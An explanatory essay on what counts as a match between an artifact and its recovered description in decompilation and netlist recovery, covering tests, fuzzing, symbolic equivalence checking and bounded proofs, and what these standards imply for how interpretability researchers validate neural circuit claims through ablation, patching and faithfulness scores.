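# What Software and Hardware Reverse Engineering Standards Imply for Claims About Neural Mechanisms

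## What does it mean for a recovered description to match the artifact?

Reverse engineering means working out how a manufactured thing works by studying the thing itself, without its plans. Programmers do it to software when the source code is lost or secret. Hardware engineers do it to chips, to look for hidden backdoors or to keep an old component in service after its documentation is lost. The thing under study is the artifact. The engineer produces a recovered description of it, which is a readable account such as source code or a hardware design. The description is useful only if it matches the artifact, and engineers check this with methods ranging from a handful of tests to proofs that a computer verifies step by step.

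Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations, make claims of much the same form. In these mechanism claims, they state that a network produces some behaviour through particular internal steps carried out by particular parts. The claims usually rest on weaker checks than engineers apply to recovered hardware. Whether the engineers' checks can transfer to neural networks depends a good deal on what "match" means, and engineers use the word in several ways.

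### What compilers and synthesis tools throw away

A programmer writes in a language such as C, with named variables, declared types (this value is a whole number, that one a piece of text) and control structures such as loops. A compiler translates the program into instructions for a processor, which needs very little of this information. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) lists what is lost. Most names and comments disappear, along with much of the type information. Loops and conditionals become jumps between addresses, and a data structure may survive only as a pattern of memory accesses. Optimisation further obscures the program's original structure, for instance when the compiler copies the body of one function into another.

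The losses are easiest to follow in CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, because its designers documented every intermediate stage. Xavier Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes 14 passes through 8 intermediate languages. An early pass removes the types and replaces C's loops with infinite loops that have exits. Later passes assign temporary values to hardware registers or stack slots, arrange the program as one list of instructions with labels and branches, and replace the stack slots with numeric offsets.

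A decompiler turns machine code back into a higher-level language, which requires guesswork. In conventional decompilers, the guesswork is visible in the output. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) mentions placeholder types such as `undefined4`, invented names such as `uVar1`, and code full of `goto` statements. Even *DeCompCert* (2026), a decompiler built specifically to reverse CompCert's output with a proof of correctness, keeps the `goto`s and recovers no structured loops.

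Chip designs lose their structure in a similar way. Engineers write digital hardware in register-transfer-level code, or RTL, a readable language with multi-bit numbers, adders and counters. Logic synthesis turns RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates, storage elements and the wires between them. In an example from *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026), the RTL expression `counter + 1` becomes a chain of XOR and AND gates, and nothing in the chain marks it as an addition. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering in *SoK*, note that people in the field call a netlist a "sea of gates".

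For a physical chip, even the netlist is a reconstruction. Engineers strip the chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and trace the wires. They make mistakes, but according to Karadağ and colleagues, nearly all methods for analysing netlists assume the netlist is error-free.

Because both translations are many-to-one, a match cannot sensibly mean that the description is identical to what the original engineer wrote. `x * 2` and `x + x` may well compile to the same instruction, and then no analysis of the binary will reveal which one the programmer typed. The strictest textual standard in use avoids this problem by comparing binaries instead of source code. Decompetition, a system described in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026), counts a decompilation as perfect when recompiling it gives the same bytes. Even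 this standard cannot confirm the names of local variables, since a programmer can rename them all without changing the instructions.

### What a trained network is

A neural network is a very large arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model, for example, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers using its parameters, and the intermediate results are called activations. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters until the outputs fit the training data. Nobody chooses the steps the trained network uses to turn input into output.

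A compiled program has original source code, with a programmer's variables and comments, and a researcher testing a decompiler can usually look it up. Shimane and colleagues found that 89 of 116 studies of machine-learning methods for decompilation support their claims by matching items of the output against a reference. An interpretability researcher ordinarily has no such reference, because the network never had source code. The researcher's one advantage is being able to read the network's parameters exactly, without imaging them through a microscope.

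Interpretability researchers typically recover a neural circuit, a subset of the network's parts that they say carries out one behaviour. One much-studied circuit continues repeated phrases. In this circuit, an attention head, a part that moves information between positions in the text, marks each token with the token that came before it. A later head uses those marks to find where the current token appeared earlier and copies the token that followed it.

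*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering a neural network into three steps: taking the network apart, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. It also warns that researchers have mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. Researchers usually validate a description by replacing the part's activity, either with a constant (ablation) or with its activity on another input (patching), and seeing what changes.

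### Four grades of match

A small function is enough to show how far apart the engineers' standards lie. Suppose the artifact is machine code that does the following, where `x` is a whole number from 0 to 255 and `s` has room for 8 bits, so that it wraps round to 0 on reaching 256:

```
A(x):
    s = 0
    for i = 1 to x:
        s = s + i
    return s
```

An analyst runs the artifact on a few inputs, sees the outputs 1, 3, 6 and 10, recognises the triangular numbers, and proposes the description D(x) = x · (x + 1) / 2, also in 8-bit arithmetic. The declared domain X is the set of inputs that the claim covers, here all 256 possible inputs.

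| Grade | Formal statement | Does D pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a test set T | ∀x ∈ T: D(x) = A(x) | Yes, for T = {0, 1, 2, 3, 10} |
| Bounded equivalence, with limit k | ∀x ∈ X with x ≤ k: D(x) = A(x) | Yes, for k = 15 |
| Full equivalence | ∀x ∈ X: D(x) = A(x) | No: it fails at x = 16 |
| Refinement | ∀x ∈ X: Beh(D, x) ⊆ Beh(A, x) | No, for the same reason |

Beh(D, x) is the set of possible behaviours of D on input x. When the description and the artifact each have exactly one possible behaviour per input, refinement and full equivalence are the same.

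D's error comes from the multiplication. For an input of 15, the product 15 × 16 is 240, which fits in 8 bits. For an input of 16, the product 16 × 17 is 272, which wraps round to 16, so D returns 8 where A returns 136. D is wrong on exactly half of the 256 inputs, so ten random tests would almost certainly have exposed the error, but inputs of 15 or less, which people tend to try first, never would. If D instead computes the product in 16 bits, halves it and keeps the lowest 8 bits, it agrees with A on every input, and running both on all 256 inputs proves this.

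Slips of this kind occur in real work. *RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to recover RTL from netlists. On one benchmark, the model's candidate kept failing until the model probed the boundary of one sum. It found that a sum of 511 contributed 511 to the output but a sum of 512 contributed −512, because the chip held the sum as a signed 10-bit number.

Unlike testing, bounded equivalence checking covers every case within a set limit, but it can miss differences beyond that limit. Alive2, a widely used checker for the LLVM compiler's optimisations, unrolls loops to a fixed depth and leaves later iterations unchecked (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*). A checker that unrolled the loop in A fifteen times would accept the faulty D.

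Refinement matters when the artifact permits more than one behaviour, as programming languages often do. C, for instance, leaves the order of evaluation partly open, and Leroy calls exact equality of behaviours "too strong to be usable" as a standard for compilers. CompCert uses a looser standard, which requires every behaviour of the compiled code to be a behaviour of the source program if the source can never go wrong. Liao and colleagues use a related definition for LLVM, in which the replacement code must return the same value as the original where the original's result is well defined, and may return anything where it is undefined.

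Suppose the artifact is an LLVM version of A that flags its additions as never overflowing. The true sum first exceeds 255 at x = 23, and from there on the artifact may return any value. A description E that returns the correct sum up to x = 22 and 255 from then on refines this artifact, and E's output never falls as x grows. But ordinary machine code is a legitimate translation of the same artifact, and it returns 253 at x = 22 and 20 at x = 23. A reader who concluded from E that the artifact's output never falls would be wrong.

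A refinement claim therefore needs to specify a direction. Conclusions about the description carry over to the artifact only if the description allows everything the artifact may do. Leroy shows that compiled code that refines its source in this sense satisfies every behavioural specification proved of the source. An analyst reading a recovered description hopes that what is proved of the description will likewise hold for the artifact.

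### Why nobody can decide equivalence in general

No algorithm can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. To see why, take any program P and build a program Q that takes a number n, runs P for n steps, and returns 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. Q is equivalent to a program that always returns 0 exactly when P never stops. An algorithm that decided equivalence would therefore also decide whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Even if Q returns 0 for every n up to 1,000,000, it could return 1 for n = 1,000,001. Leroy points out that, as a result of this undecidability, a tool that checks a compiler's output against its source must sometimes reject a correct translation because it cannot establish the match.

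The difficulty in comparing finite logic circuits is the time it can take. A circuit of gates with n input bits and no memory has 2ⁿ possible inputs, which can in principle all be tried. Tang and colleagues did so for a circuit with 16 input bits, or 65,536 cases. At 64 bits, a machine that checked a billion cases a second would need more than 580 years. Engineers instead use a logic solver to determine whether the two circuits differ on any input. This is often fast, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. A check therefore has three possible outcomes, which Tang and colleagues label equivalent, not equivalent and unknown, and one that runs out of time counts as unknown.

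Memory makes a match harder to check, because a circuit with n bits of storage can be in any of 2ⁿ states. *Endogenous Interpretation* (Nappa, 2026) separates the tractable cases from the hard ones. If a system is deterministic, meaning that each state and input lead to only one next state, and all its states are listed, a computer can quickly find the smallest equivalent deterministic system. However, the list grows exponentially with the number of bits. A nondeterministic description, in which the same state and input may lead to several next states, can be far smaller, but deciding whether one of a given size exists is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than the solver's question above. Comparing two systems is just as hard when they are nondeterministic, for example because the analyst can see only part of their state.

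A neural network on a real computer is also a finite system. It uses numbers of fixed precision and takes inputs of limited length, so Turing's undecidability result does not strictly apply. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different thousand-token inputs, far too many to check one by one. Networks also lack the regular logical structure that solvers handle well. Any realistic equivalence claim for a language model will therefore have to specify a domain much smaller than everything the model might read.

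### Same outputs, same steps, or a simpler account

All four grades concern outputs. The corrected version of D, which uses a 16-bit product, is fully equivalent to A, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. But A performs x additions and no multiplications, while D performs one multiplication. Someone who offered D as an account of what the machine code does internally would be making a false claim about mechanism, even though they could prove equivalence.

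Reverse engineers mostly do not mind if a recovered description has different inner steps from the original, because those steps had already changed when the artifact was built. Nappa observes that compilers preserve input-output behaviour but not necessarily intermediate states, the order of evaluation or the layout of memory. Tang and colleagues point out that a single function has many equivalent RTL forms, from an algebraic expression to a table of cases, with different logic structures. This freedom is useful for redesigning a chip, as one form may yield a smaller or faster circuit than another. But it is the central difficulty in explaining how a network arrives at its answers, because a mechanism claim is about the inner steps.

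Simplicity is a separate criterion. Anyone can transcribe machine code into C one instruction at a time, or a netlist into RTL one gate at a time, but the copy explains nothing, even though it has the same outputs and nearly the same steps. Efe and colleagues noticed that such a copy passes their equivalence proof, so they also require the recovered RTL to use far fewer logical operators than the netlist. Nappa defines the goal as finding a system with a short description among all those with the same observable behaviour.

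These requirements trade off against each other. The network's parameters describe its outputs and steps without error, but there are too many for a person to read. A one-sentence summary of a neural circuit is readable, but it almost certainly omits some of what the circuit does. Much of the disagreement over whether somebody has "reverse engineered" a network behaviour arises because people have different kinds of match in mind.

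### Where the comparison came from

Interpretability researchers have themselves compared neural networks to software. Chris Olah's informal essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022) matches the program binary to the network's parameters, the processor to the network's architecture, the program's memory to the network's activations, and a variable to a neuron or a direction in activation space. Olah credits part of this comparison to earlier work by Chelsea Voss and colleagues.

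Olah argues that nobody can understand a network by checking what it does on every possible input, because the number of inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Programmers face the same problem, but they can read code, which compactly describes a program's behaviour over the whole input space. Code makes sense only to a reader who knows what the variables stand for, so Olah concludes that finding the network's variables, the units into which its activations divide, is arguably the central task. The analogy is weaker here, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things and so do not work as variables.

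The analogy between mechanistic interpretability and reverse engineering came with an ambitious goal. The researcher Neel Nanda, asked on the podcast AXRP (2023) what mechanistic interpretability is, began by comparing it to reverse engineering a compiled binary back to its source code. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the aim as specifying a network's computation as explicitly as pseudocode.

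In December 2022, Nanda wrote up a call with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering both software and hardware, in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Yona said that software reverse engineers seldom try to be fully rigorous or to recover a whole program, and that doing so is "a massive waste of time". Experts start from strong expectations about how a programmer would have done the job, make educated guesses, and look for the few observations that would distinguish between them.

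In one of Yona's examples, a program rejects a wrong serial number with a pop-up window. To find the code that checks the number, the analyst sets a breakpoint on every call that opens a pop-up, enters a wrong number, and sees which breakpoint triggers. The chain of function calls active at that moment leads to the checking code, so the analyst doesn't need to read the rest of the program. This surprised Nanda, who had pictured full decompilation as the goal. Yona also said the fields differ greatly because software represents its inputs in standard ways that an analyst can look up, whereas in a neural network, finding the representations is most of the work.

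Florian Magin, who had spent three years on automated reverse engineering at a research institute, replied that the notes left out the tools. Magin argued that experts can skim and guess because decades of engineering have gone into programs such as IDA, Ghidra and Binary Ninja. Before the analyst looks at anything, these programs trace the binary's control flow and data flow and rebuild something close to C, which can take up to several hours for a large binary. Magin thought interpretability researchers could learn more from this automated layer than from the habits of the analysts who use it. Yona agreed that graph representations of code were probably the most critical step, but did not agree that they had required decades of work.

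Yona's remarks conflate completeness with rigour. An analyst may care about only one function in a million and still want certainty about that function. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Nanda, by then head of the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, no longer hoped to reverse engineer models fully. The summary of that interview suggests that catching 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still help, alongside other techniques. This position concerns how much of a model to describe and leaves open how strictly to check those descriptions.

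Everyday reverse engineering is a poor guide to what counts as a match, because the task itself checks the analyst's work. If a guess about a serial number is wrong, the pop-up comes back. Stricter standards developed where no such check exists, in high-assurance work and among people who build tools, whose mistakes pass unnoticed to every user. Leroy makes the same distinction. For ordinary software, testing the finished program is good enough, and it will probably expose compiler bugs along with the others. For safety-critical software, testing reaches its limits and proof has to supplement it. A claim about a network's mechanism rarely comes with an automatic check, and when someone offers such a claim as a reason to trust the network, it resembles Leroy's safety-critical case.

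## What do tests show about decompiled code?

Most checks on how decompiled code behaves are tests, which are easy to set up because the original binary supplies the right answer for any input. First, a decompiler turns the binary, or a single function from it, into C, and a compiler turns the C back into machine code. A small program called a harness then runs the original and the recompiled copy on the same input and compares their outputs.

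Much raw output fails at the second step. Hu, Wang and Leach (2026), in *Revisiting Re-executability*, ran the decompiler Ghidra on functions from two benchmarks. Only 18.8% of the results from ExeBench and 10.8% of those from DecompileBench compiled without repair. Repairing the rest can change what the code does. Zou, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *D-Helix*, describe a repair tool that raised the share of Ghidra's functions that compile from 24.9% to 72.4%. The tool may give an undefined variable a default type and value, which can introduce errors the decompiler did not make.

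The comparison depends on what counts as an output. A function can return a value, write to memory supplied by the caller, change global variables or print something. Zou and colleagues compare only return values, while Hu and colleagues also compare the memory buffers passed to the function. A copy that gets the return value and buffers right but corrupts a global variable would pass both checks.

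Research on decompilers built from large language models relies mainly on two scores. Recompilability is the share of outputs that compile, and re-executability is the share that also pass a fixed set of supplied tests. Neither score fully measures what researchers want to know, which is whether the decompiled code behaves like the original. *Decaf* (2026) counts a decompilation as correct if the recompiled binary is functionally equivalent to the original, but its experiments approximate this with test cases because general verification is too hard. Recompilability can also rise while fewer outputs behave like the original. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* reports this for LLM4Decompile, a language model that rewrites Ghidra's output. On 291 library functions from GitHub, the rewriting raised the share that compiled from 75% to 90% but lowered the share that behaved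 like the original on every input tried from 74% to 62%.

### How ten tests can miss an error

The ExeBench function `decode6` turns an index `v` into a position (x, y) on a grid. The grid is divided into vertical bands six columns wide, though the last band can have a different width. On a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high, the first two bands hold 48 cells each and the last band is 4 columns wide. Index 100 therefore lies 4 cells into the last band, and the function returns (12, 6).

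SK2Decompile, another language-model decompiler, produced a version that uses one variable for both the standard width of 6 and the width of the current band. In the last band this variable drops to 4, so the code treats the earlier bands as 4 columns wide too. For index 100 it returns (8, −2), which is off the grid. The version still passes all ten of the benchmark's tests because none of them reaches the last band. It was right on 70 of the 100 inputs generated for *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*.

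As with the triangular-number formula, the problem was where the tests came from. Ten inputs drawn at random from those 100 would have had only about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of missing the error, but every argument in the supplied tests lay between 0 and 124.

### What a run of passes establishes

The same arithmetic shows how much a run of passes is worth. Let Q be the distribution from which the tester draws inputs, and let p be the probability that an input from Q exposes a difference between the artifact and the recovered description. If the draws are independent, the probability that n tests all pass is

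(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

If p were 3/n or more, this probability would be at most e⁻³, just under 0.05. So after n passes and no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. This upper bound is 30% after ten passes (the exact figure is 26%) and 0.3% after a thousand. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million passes.

The bound does not depend on how the artifact works, so it holds for a neural network as well as for a binary. But it requires that the test inputs be drawn at random and that the description be fixed before the draws, and both conditions are easy to break. Tests that a programmer picked by hand are not random draws, so ten supplied tests do not strictly support even the 30% figure. If a language model revises its code until it passes ten particular tests, those passes partly reflect the revision, and the tester needs fresh inputs.

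Most importantly, the bound applies only to inputs drawn from Q. If a decompiled parser matches the original on a million well-formed files, that is evidence that the two rarely differ on well-formed files. An attacker will send other kinds of input, and even a difference on one input in a billion is enough if the attacker searches for it.

### Fuzzing and coverage

Drawing more inputs from the same distribution soon becomes wasteful. If a function treats one 32-bit number specially, a random draw hits that number about once in 4.3 billion attempts, so ten million tests would almost certainly miss it. Testers can find code that has never run by measuring coverage, which records the lines and branches that the tests have exercised. The ten tests in the study by Hu and colleagues exercised 81.8% of lines and 74.7% of branches on average, so they would have missed any errors in the remaining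 quarter of the branches.

A coverage-guided fuzzer makes small changes to existing inputs, keeps those that reach new code, and changes them again. Differential fuzzing runs the resulting inputs through both the original and the copy and checks whether their behavior differs. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* does this with Decompile-Diverge, which fuzzes the reference function for up to ten minutes and then replays the collected inputs on every decompiled version. It compares return values, bytes written and global variables, and records crashes and hangs.

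Of 12,133 decompiled functions that had passed every supplied test, 4.9% differed from the original on at least one fuzzed input. In 77% of these cases, the decompiled function produced a different result without crashing, so a user would have little reason to notice. Fuzzing also missed some differences, since 1.2% of all functions scored both ways failed a supplied test but matched the original on every fuzzed input. The observed rate of disagreement is therefore a lower bound on the true rate.

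The study also covered 287 functions with publicly disclosed security flaws, each with an input that crashes the original. For 25 of them, LLM4Decompile's version compiled but no longer crashed on that input. This never happened with raw Ghidra output, though far less of it compiled. An analyst who searched LLM4Decompile's clean C for the flaw might well conclude the program never had one.

Fuzzing results can also be used to revise decompiled code. The system in *CHISEL-ing Back Source Code with AI-enabled Iterative Recovery* (2026) needs no supplied tests. It reports compiler errors and fuzzing disagreements to a language model, which revises the code. If no version passes both checks, the system returns the best one found, so the returned code has not necessarily passed. *Bin2Wrong* (2025) fuzzes decompilers instead of individual functions, varying the source program, compiler, optimisation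 level and file format. It found 48 new bugs, of which developers confirmed 30. These bugs show a good deal about where decompilers go wrong, but they don't directly show whether a particular function was decompiled correctly.

Coverage-guided testing can also miss differences. Decompile-Diverge generates its inputs based on which code they run in the original program, so the fuzzer isn't guided towards special cases that exist only in the decompiled version. Running a line once also shows only what it did with one set of values.

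### Searching for a disagreement directly

Hu and colleagues open with an example that full coverage would not catch. A function decides whether a request to read part of a buffer stays inside it. The request consists of an offset, where reading starts, and a length. Take a buffer of 4,096 bytes, with all numbers held as unsigned 32-bit integers:

```
original:   accept if offset <= 4096 and length <= 4096 - offset
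candidate:  accept if offset + length <= 4096
```

The two behave the same on ordinary requests. Both accept offset 4,000 with length 96, which ends exactly at the boundary, and both refuse offset 4,000 with length 97. They differ at offset 16 with length 4,294,967,280. The true sum is 2³², one more than the largest 32-bit number, so it wraps to 0. The candidate compares 0 with 4,096 and accepts a request for almost 4 gigabytes from a 4-kilobyte buffer, while the original refuses it.

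The ordinary tests exercise both of the candidate's possible outcomes, accept and refuse, but miss the error. Random testing would also be slow to find it. About one in a million of all possible offset and length pairs triggers the error, so by the bound above, a tester would need about three million uniform draws for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A tester who drew only offsets and lengths below 10,000, which is a sensible range, would never see it.

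Symbolic comparison uses calculation to look for an input on which the original and the candidate produce different outputs. A symbolic execution engine runs the code with unknowns in place of numbers. Whenever a branch could go either way, the engine follows both directions and records the condition for each. Each completed path has a condition on the inputs and a formula for the output. The tool takes one path from each program and uses a logic solver to search for an input that satisfies both conditions and makes the outputs differ. In the buffer example, it would pair the path where the original refuses the input with the path where the candidate accepts it. The solver would then search for an offset and a length whose true sum is too big but wraps around to a small number, such as 16 and 4,294,967,280.

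Hu and colleagues built this into a system called SymDec. A language model revises Ghidra's output until it compiles and passes ten tests. SymDec then explores the original and recompiled binaries separately, alternating between code it has not yet visited and paths with unusual histories, since code that has already run may still behave incorrectly on other values. When the solver finds a possible counterexample, SymDec runs both binaries on it and confirms a difference only if their outputs differ. A confirmed difference is therefore real even if the symbolic model of the program was faulty. SymDec then returns the input and both outputs to the language model for another revision.

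The evaluation used 120 functions, 60 from each benchmark. Compiling each one for two processor types at four optimisation levels gave 960 tasks. To measure what tests miss, Hu and colleagues took the first candidate from each repair run to pass all ten tests. Symbolic comparison found confirmed differences in 4.5% of these candidates, and fuzzing found them in 2.4%. The symbolic engine had 60 seconds to explore each binary and the fuzzer had 120 seconds in total, so symbolic comparison's higher detection rate did not come from a longer search.

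Those percentages count differences found, and the search often did not finish. SymDec's verifier can report no difference, a confirmed difference or an inconclusive result. The published results break down the unfinished cases further. For the final candidates that passed all ten tests, they were as follows, as a share of all tasks:

| Verdict | What happened | DecompileBench | ExeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
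| No difference | Every comparison finished and none found a difference | 50.2% | 62.7% |
| Partial | The comparisons that finished found none, but some did not finish | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Timeout | The analysis ran out of time | 28.1% | 14.4% |
| Confirmed difference | Replay reproduced a difference | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Other | Remaining outcomes | 1.8% | 2.8% |

A "no difference" result is much stronger than ten passed tests because it covers every input in the modelled domain, including those random testing would almost never reach, and does not depend on a distribution of inputs. But the equivalence is bounded, since SymDec gives each buffer a finite size, limits recursion and replaces some library functions with simplified models. Unlike a confirmed difference, the result is only as reliable as those models. "Partial" and "timeout" should not count as weak passes, because the unfinished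 paths may be the complicated ones where a decompiler makes errors.

Across both benchmarks, 97.2% of tasks ended with a candidate that passed its ten tests, and 56.5% ended with one for which a stronger check also finished and found no difference. In about 40% of tasks, the candidate passed its tests but the stronger check was inconclusive. One cause was floating-point arithmetic, which neural networks use for almost all their computation. It appears in about a fifth of the functions, and solvers handle it badly when code also manipulates the underlying bits.

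The counterexamples also helped repair the code. Hu and colleagues gave a language model one attempt to fix code that compiled but failed at least one test. Given only the failing tests, the model produced code that passed all ten tests in 90.1% of attempts. Adding fuzzing results raised this to 90.7%, and adding symbolic results raised it to 93.3%.

### Which decompiler was wrong?

Zou and colleagues had earlier applied symbolic comparison to decompilers on a larger scale. Their system, D-Helix, processed 2,004 real binaries and object files with Ghidra and with angr, an open-source analysis toolkit that includes a decompiler. It reported 4,515 wrongly decompiled functions. Ghidra produced 443 of these, about 1% of the 36,628 functions analysed, and angr produced 4,071, about 26% of 15,877 (the two counts add up to one fewer than the reported total). In a sample of 500 of angr's errors,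 30% were functions with a name but no body.

Some of Ghidra's errors were harder to spot. In one, the original code compared a character with 128, but the decompiled code compared it with −128. Both numbers have the same 8-bit pattern, and Ghidra had shortened the constant to 8 bits without tracking its sign. D-Helix traced the error by switching Ghidra's simplification rules on and off until the two versions agreed. This pointed to two rules that caused the error only in combination. The method repaired 72 of the 443 functions.

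D-Helix's error counts are less certain than SymDec's confirmed differences, because D-Helix reports an error as soon as the solver finds one, without replaying the input on the real binary. It also simplifies the program to keep the analysis manageable. It starts with memory filled with zeros, replaces a call to another function with a crude sum of the arguments' lowest bytes, and, if exploration takes too long, stops following a branch that has already run twice. In the samples Zou and colleagues checked by hand, such shortcuts caused all the false alarms.

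D-Helix also misses errors for reasons unrelated to the solver. It starts from the intermediate code that the decompiler's first stage produces, not from the machine code, so it can test only the stages after that. If the first stage misreads an instruction, the original and the copy contain the same mistake and match. D-Helix also relies on the decompiler's guess about a function's arguments, and this reliance caused every miss in the hand-checked samples.

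### Functions that agree in programs that fail

All these methods check functions one at a time, and a program can fail even when most of the functions checked look right. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured both individual functions and whole programs. The team wrote 240 small functions, grouped them into 8 source files and compiled the files in many configurations, producing 640 binaries. Five decompilers processed each binary, and a language model had up to 50 rounds to make each result compile. With GLM-4.7, 3,200 attempts produced 1,945 working builds.

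Only 1.2% of those 1,945 programs printed exactly what the original printed. Another 15.7% printed some of the results correctly, and 81.2% failed. Yet when Liu and colleagues recorded the values going into and out of individual functions, 78.5% of the records matched. For angr, the figure was 91.3%, although 89.5% of its programs failed.

Part of the gap arises because errors accumulate across functions. The programs contain 30 functions on average. If each function were right with probability 0.785, independently of the others, fewer than one program in a thousand would get everything right. But nearly every program would then get something right and score as partial, so accumulated independent errors don't explain the high failure rate.

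One reason the program-level score is lower than the function-level score is that the function-level score includes only calls that Liu and colleagues could pair between the original and the copy. Only 1,203 of the 1,945 programs had any such calls. A program that crashed before its first comparable call lowers the program-level score but doesn't affect the function-level score. This cannot explain the whole gap, because even if all 742 programs without comparable calls failed, at least 838 of the other 1,203 must have failed too. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases to missing side effects, changes in the order of output, and errors in code outside the matched calls.

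The exact percentages may be unreliable because the paper's summary conflicts with one of its tables. In the summary, the best pairing is the decompiler IDA with the repair model Qwen3.5-Plus, at 22.3% exact or partial matches, but in the table for GLM-4.7, IDA reaches 29.7%. This inconsistency is far too small to explain the gap between the two levels. High agreement among the parts that survive for comparison is weak evidence about the whole unless the tester also reports how many parts dropped out and why.

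## How are claims about neural circuits tested?

Unlike a decompiled function, which a tester can compile and run on its own, a neural circuit cannot run alone because its parts take input from the rest of the network as well as from each other. Researchers therefore run the whole network and overwrite the activity of everything outside the circuit. If the network still produces the behaviour, the circuit is, in some sense, enough to produce it.

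The standard example is a neural circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model can correctly complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task, made up of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and much of the later work on testing uses it.

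### Keeping the circuit, then removing it

Khadka (2026) explains in *MechRL* that before any test, the researcher picks a behaviour, collects prompts that elicit it, and divides the network into parts and the connections between them, called edges. At the usual level of detail, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. The researcher also needs a numerical measure of how strongly the model shows the behaviour. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. When the task is to predict a name, a common measure is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one.

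The sufficiency test leaves the circuit intact and ablates or patches the rest of the network. Patching requires a second sentence with a different answer, such as one in which Mary buys the flowers. The researcher runs the network on the original sentence but sets every part outside the circuit to the activity it had on the second sentence. Information that the answer is Mary can then reach the output only through the circuit.

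Replacing a part's activity with different values tests slightly different claims. Setting the activity to zero removes everything the part supplies, including what it supplies on every prompt, such as a signal that the next word should be a name. Replacing it with the part's average activity over many prompts, or its activity on a similar prompt, keeps what the prompts have in common and removes only what varies.

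The necessity test instead overwrites the circuit and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Khadka ran it on circuits for seven behaviours in GPT-2 small, each with between 480 and 1,175 edges, and found that overwriting them removed almost all of each behaviour.

The sufficiency and necessity tests are each easy to pass alone, because the whole network is always sufficient and removing parts that every task depends on will destroy any behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends a third measure, specificity, which divides the effect on the target behaviour by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of others. It also recommends comparing the circuit with random sets of parts of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) made this comparison for 75 circuits, using 100 random sets of edges for each, and every circuit outperformed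 all 100.

### The faithfulness ratio

Researchers usually report sufficiency as a ratio. Let m(N) be the average logit difference of the full network, m(C) that of the circuit with everything else overwritten, and m(∅) that of the network with every part overwritten. Then

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Suppose the full network favours the right name by 3.0. When everything is patched from sentences with the opposite answer, it favours the wrong name by 3.0, so m(∅) is −3.0. If the circuit favours the right name by 2.1, its faithfulness is 5.1 / 6.0, or 85%. Some researchers leave out the baseline and divide 2.1 by 3.0, which gives 70% for the same measurements.

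The ratio can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48. Such a circuit does not match the full network's behaviour well, perhaps because it omits parts that suppress the behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that a negative value means the circuit does worse than the fully ablated network.

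Averages can hide errors in both directions. Take two prompts, and leave out the baseline for simplicity:

| | Full network | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,000% |
| Ratio of the averages | 2.05 | 2.00 | 98% |
| Average of the ratios | | | 538% |

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that extreme values on prompts like the second come from dividing by a small number and do not indicate major defects in the circuit. This reasonably explains the 1,000%, but the 98% is still misleading because it hides errors of about 1.0 on both prompts, which cancel out. Khadka's score avoids this problem by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities. The divergence is zero when the sets are identical and positive otherwise, so errors on different prompts cannot cancel.

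Circuit size complicates comparisons further, since a larger circuit can usually reproduce more. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) present in *MIB*, scores a discovery method over many sizes at once. For each of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them, the method supplies a circuit Cₖ, where k is the share of edges. Two areas summarise the results:

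- Circuit performance ratio: CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk, where higher is better.
- Circuit–model distance: CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, where 0 is best.

If a circuit has a faithfulness of 1.3, the excess over 1 raises CPR but counts as an error of 0.3 in CMD. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding parts that promote a behaviour and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including the parts that work against the behaviour.

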